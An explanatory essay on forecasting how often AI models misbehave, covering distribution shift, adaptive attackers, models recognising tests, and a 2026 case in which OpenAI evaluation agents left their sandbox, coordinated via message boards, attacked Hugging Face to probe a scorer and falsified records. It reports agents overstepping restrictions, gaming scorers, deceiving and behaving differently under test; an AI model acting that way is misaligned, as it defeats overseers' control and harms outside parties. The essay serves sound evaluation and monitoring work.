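We have a mathematical reason to expect classifiers to be somewhat sensitive to small changes in their input. Goldwasser and colleagues cite proofs that, in d dimensions, a random input is very likely to lie within a distance on the order of √d of the boundary between categories. If an input were a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, changing on the order of 100 of them could change its category. Ordinary text is far from random, however, so we can't infer from these proofs how sensitive a language model is to a typical rewording.

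In long agent runs, small differences have more opportunities to matter. Suppose two copies of an agent start the same task, and at every step there is a 1% chance that they act differently. They have an even chance of diverging within 69 steps, and less than a 1% chance of having acted identically through 500. But they could still reach the same result, as when two coding agents read the files in a different order and make the same repair. To find out whether small changes affect the outcome, an evaluator would have to run the same task many times from slightly different starting points and compare how the runs end. The experiments on rewording and question order covered only single answers and short conversations, so they can't show whether small changes affect the outcome of long runs.

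The meteorologist Edward Lorenz distinguished practical limits on prediction, which come from imperfect methods and measurements, from intrinsic limits, which would remain even with the best possible ones. Weather forecasters face both, because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly and tiny errors grow. An evaluator can record a prompt exactly and run the model on it. The sensitivity in these experiments is therefore a practical limit on forecasts made before the exact wording is known, and doesn't show that a language model has an intrinsic limit like the atmosphere's. An agent that works with people and live websites is harder to predict, because a record of its first prompt doesn't include what those people and websites will do next.

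## What happens to a forecast when the model, its users or its tasks change?

Even an exact failure rate from a test applies only to the conditions of that test. The inputs in deployment may differ from those tested, which statisticians call *distribution shift*. Users may bring new requests, attackers may adapt to refusals, and developers may add tools or let tasks run longer. A model may also act differently when it recognises a test.

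### New requests from users

Suppose a model fails once in a million ordinary chats and once in 1,000 agent tasks. If agent tasks make up 0.1% of the test conversations, the forecast is about 2 failures per million uses. If agent tasks then grow to 5% of real use, the true rate is about 51 per million, although the model hasn't changed.

An evaluator who knows the new mix can correct the forecast by weighting each kind of conversation by its new share. But a million test conversations would contain only about 1,000 agent tasks and, on average, one failure among them. The chance of seeing no failures in those tasks is 37%, and in that case the correction makes the forecast worse. The evaluator can't make this correction if the old data contain no agent tasks.

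Williams and colleagues list several things that can change the mix of conversations, including world events, the seasons, new outside tools and privacy rules that alter which conversations a developer may replay. They found that such changes caused only modest errors in their GPT-5.4 forecasts, but warn that this is not evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

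### Attackers who react to refusals

An attacker's next message depends on how the model answered the last one, so past conversations contain attacks that people adapted to the old model. Suppose one trick used to work and the new model always refuses it. Replaying old conversations on the new model would then give a forecast of zero failures from attacks. After release, attackers drop that trick and find another that works 20% of the time. Replaying more conversations would have given the same forecast, because nobody had a reason to try the second trick while the first one worked.

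Persistence also makes the risk per attacker higher than the risk per message. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 39% chance. Real attackers learn from refusals, so their later attempts may be more likely to succeed. The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tried show how much a change of wording can raise the chance of success, even though nobody had designed them to be more effective. A replay that generates only one reply can't measure this risk, because it stops before the attacker can respond.

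A red team with a realistic budget can estimate the chance that a determined attacker succeeds. The evaluator still has to guess how many such attackers there will be, and that number may grow once someone publishes a working method.

AI agents can cause the same difficulty without a human attacker. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an unreleased model trained to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their test environment, but this one often kept looking for a way around them. The fact that a restriction had reliably stopped earlier models was therefore weak evidence that it would stop the new one.

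### Longer tasks

In one internal test, OpenAI told this model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions called for a public post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed those instructions and spent an hour getting past the restrictions that should have prevented the post.

A test that ended after 30 minutes would have recorded no failure. After 10,000 such tests, the rule of three would have put the failure rate in the first half-hour below 3 in 10,000, but that bound would not have applied to the second half-hour.

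A forecast extrapolated from short runs to long ones will be too low if the hourly risk rises as a run goes on. A constant risk of 0.1% per hour adds up to about 15% over a week, but OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which suggests that the hourly risk does rise.

Longer tasks can also change what counts as failure. OpenAI describes sequences in which each action looked acceptable but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. A grader that marks one action at a time will pass every step of such a run, so the forecast needs a grader that judges the whole run.

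### Models that recognise a test

Write a for the share of tests that a model recognises, g for its failure rate in those tests and f for its failure rate in the others. An evaluator who doesn't know which tests the model recognised will measure

test rate = a × g + (1 − a) × f

Suppose a model fails in 100 per 100,000 conversations it takes to be real (f) and 1 per 100,000 it takes to be tests (g), and that it recognises 99% of tests. Its failure rate in testing is then about 2 per 100,000. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use is about 95 per 100,000, so a forecast based on the test rate is nearly 50 times too low.

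The size of this error depends on what counts as recognition. GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all traditional tests when asked, but it mentioned an alignment test in its own reasoning in at most about 27% of cases. If only recognition that appears in its reasoning affects behaviour, the test rate in the example is 73 per 100,000 and the forecast is about a quarter too low.

Discarding the tests that a model recognised as tests isn't a safe correction, because the most dangerous scenarios may also be the most obviously artificial. The remaining tests could then be milder than real use.

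To measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, an experimenter has to vary that recognition and keep the task the same. Two experiments described earlier don't do this. Santos-Grueiro trained the difference into the model, and *The Shadow Self* changed the apparent consequences of an action as well as whether the situation looked like a test. Williams and colleagues found that awareness of a test seemed to influence GPT-5.2's decisions more often in traditional alignment tests than in simulated deployments. Their evidence comes from reading the model's reasoning, so it can't show what the model would have done without that awareness.

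Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In the Hugging Face incident, agents knew they were in an evaluation, and much of their misconduct was an attempt to deceive its automated scorer. For behaviour of that kind, g may be higher than f, and the test rate would then overestimate the rate in ordinary use.

### Warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with the research group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of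 them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The attack had a long run-up, which OpenAI set out in a technical report in August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | In training, an agent with a task it couldn't complete tried to reach the internet |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving messages for one another on a service they shared |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet; around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
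| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run; the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 5 July | Staff found that the shared service had been compromised and took it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert and connected its agents to the attack |

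Agents had already shown most parts of the behaviour, including contact with one another and access to the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Part of the problem was that the information didn't reach the leaders responsible for incident response, who in early July didn't know how significant the message board was.

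OpenAI found other signs in the training records, but only afterwards, when it knew what to look for. Its reviewers searched the models' written reasoning and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing of the surrounding systems had increased during training. Unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, had risen sharply, so someone who tracked only the total would have forecast no change.

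### Which conditions were new?

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. These conditions weren't rare individually, though their combination may have been unexpected. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been exchanging messages since May.

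Impossible tasks were common too. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might have no solution, and 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An evaluator could have recorded this condition before the attack by listing the tasks that no model had solved.

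The number of agents mattered as well. In an invented example, one agent in 10,000 starts a message board, and half of all agents join a board if one exists. A test of 100 isolated agents has a 1% chance of including an agent that would start one. In a run of 20,000 agents that share a service, the chance is 86%, and if one starts a board, about 10,000 agents join it. Multiplying the rate from the isolated test by 20,000 gives a forecast of only two agents using a board.

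The agents' aims would also have been hard to forecast. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that they had worked out a general way to produce the answers within hours, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer. A forecaster who assumed that the agents wanted only the answers would have expected them to stop once they had those answers.

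Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, made a similar mistake after the event. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* lists five things she got wrong before she saw the evidence. She had expected a few separate escapes and an attempt to steal answers, but she hadn't expected agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to try so hard to falsify the records of what they had done. She had already seen OpenAI's first public account when she formed these expectations, so a forecaster in June would have had an even harder task.

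It is still unclear how much each condition contributed. METR focused its investigation on 7 to 13 July and could not question the research model, which OpenAI had shut down. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objects that the investigators seem to have been unable to remove one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour persisted.

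After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily models attack outside systems during ExploitGym and found that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. A forecast based on research use would therefore be much too high for customers, and the reverse forecast would be much too low. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out that neither the GitHub post nor the Hugging Face attack involved a version that the public could use, so a forecast that starts at public release would have missed both.

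### A warning before release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release because of internal test results. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at completing difficult tasks, and OpenAI plans to investigate why its behaviour got worse. The persistence that makes a model useful may again have contributed to this behaviour.

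This time the tests gave a warning early enough to act on. This was easier than forecasting the July attack because OpenAI already knew that models might exceed their authority or misreport their work, and could test for both. OpenAI also only had to find that the new model was worse than the old one, not estimate how often it would do these things in use.

Nobody can score this forecast, because the model has no public users whose conversations would show how often it misbehaves. The warning could have been a false alarm, or it could have understated the danger. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse in two safety evaluations. The original Wall Street Journal report didn't name the evaluations, so outsiders can't judge how large the difference was.

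### Recent data and tests based on incidents

When users change, a developer can reduce the resulting forecast error by testing on recent conversations. Williams and colleagues got better forecasts from their recent private conversations than from the older public ones in WildChat.

When a model gets a new ability, there are no past conversations that use it. OpenAI instead turned failures from limited internal use of its long-running model into new tests. It reports that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use, though it gives no figures. It also replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. The replay checked only failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it gives little evidence about new kinds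 of failure.

### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group, compares the results with the forecast, and revises the forecast before letting more people in. To decide how fast to expand access, the developer can use the earlier Bayesian formula for an observer who starts out ignorant of the failure rate, n/(n + m). If each stage doubles the total number of uses, that observer should expect a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next stage. If each stage raises the total tenfold, the chance is 90%, and the expected number of failures is nine.

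Going from 10,000 uses to a billion takes 17 doublings but only five tenfold steps. A developer that expands in tenfold steps must be able to tolerate several failures before it can react. The formula also assumes that new users resemble the old ones, but a company's own staff may use a model very differently from the public. The forecast for each stage should therefore account for the people and tools it will add.

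OpenAI has tried staged release. Limited internal use exposed failures that its earlier tests had missed, so the company paused access, added safeguards and then restored access. In its post of 20 July, it said it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. The same day, it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. The two findings are compatible because the attack came from evaluations that ran without those safeguards, but they show that a good record in one setting may be weak evidence about another. OpenAI's post gives no numerical forecast for any stage, so the forecasting part of the method remains untested in this case.

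### Measuring after release, and allowing for error

Continuous monitoring can show that conditions have changed before the next planned test. In July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice the renewed activity that led to the attack. In a separate incident on 20 September, a training agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring flagged this after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That response was still slow by the standard of OpenAI's August plan, under which staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a page.

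OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This claim was made in hindsight, so the September case is better evidence, although it is only one case.

Forecasters outside the companies depend on what developers disclose. Transformer estimates that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub post at least ten weeks after it happened. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies. Forecasters could score their predictions against a complete log, and could calculate incident rates if they also knew the number of runs.

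A forecaster can also add a margin for shift, for example by multiplying the forecast rate by the factor by which past forecasts were wrong. For the GPT-5 models, most of the forecasts by Williams and colleagues were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Multiplying a forecast of 2 per 100,000 by five gives a planning figure of 10 per 100,000. The same margin would have been too small for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4, where the forecast was 21 times too low. A margin large enough to cover that case would make most other forecasts too vague to be useful.

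Such margins are still only a proposal for rare AI behaviours. They would also have to come from changes of a similar size, since forecast errors between two similar chatbots are a poor guide to errors in going from a chatbot to thousands of agents that share a service. A margin can't help with a behaviour that nobody has forecast, because there is no rate to multiply. Developers can still prepare for such a behaviour by limiting what an agent can reach, so that the behaviour does less damage when it first appears.
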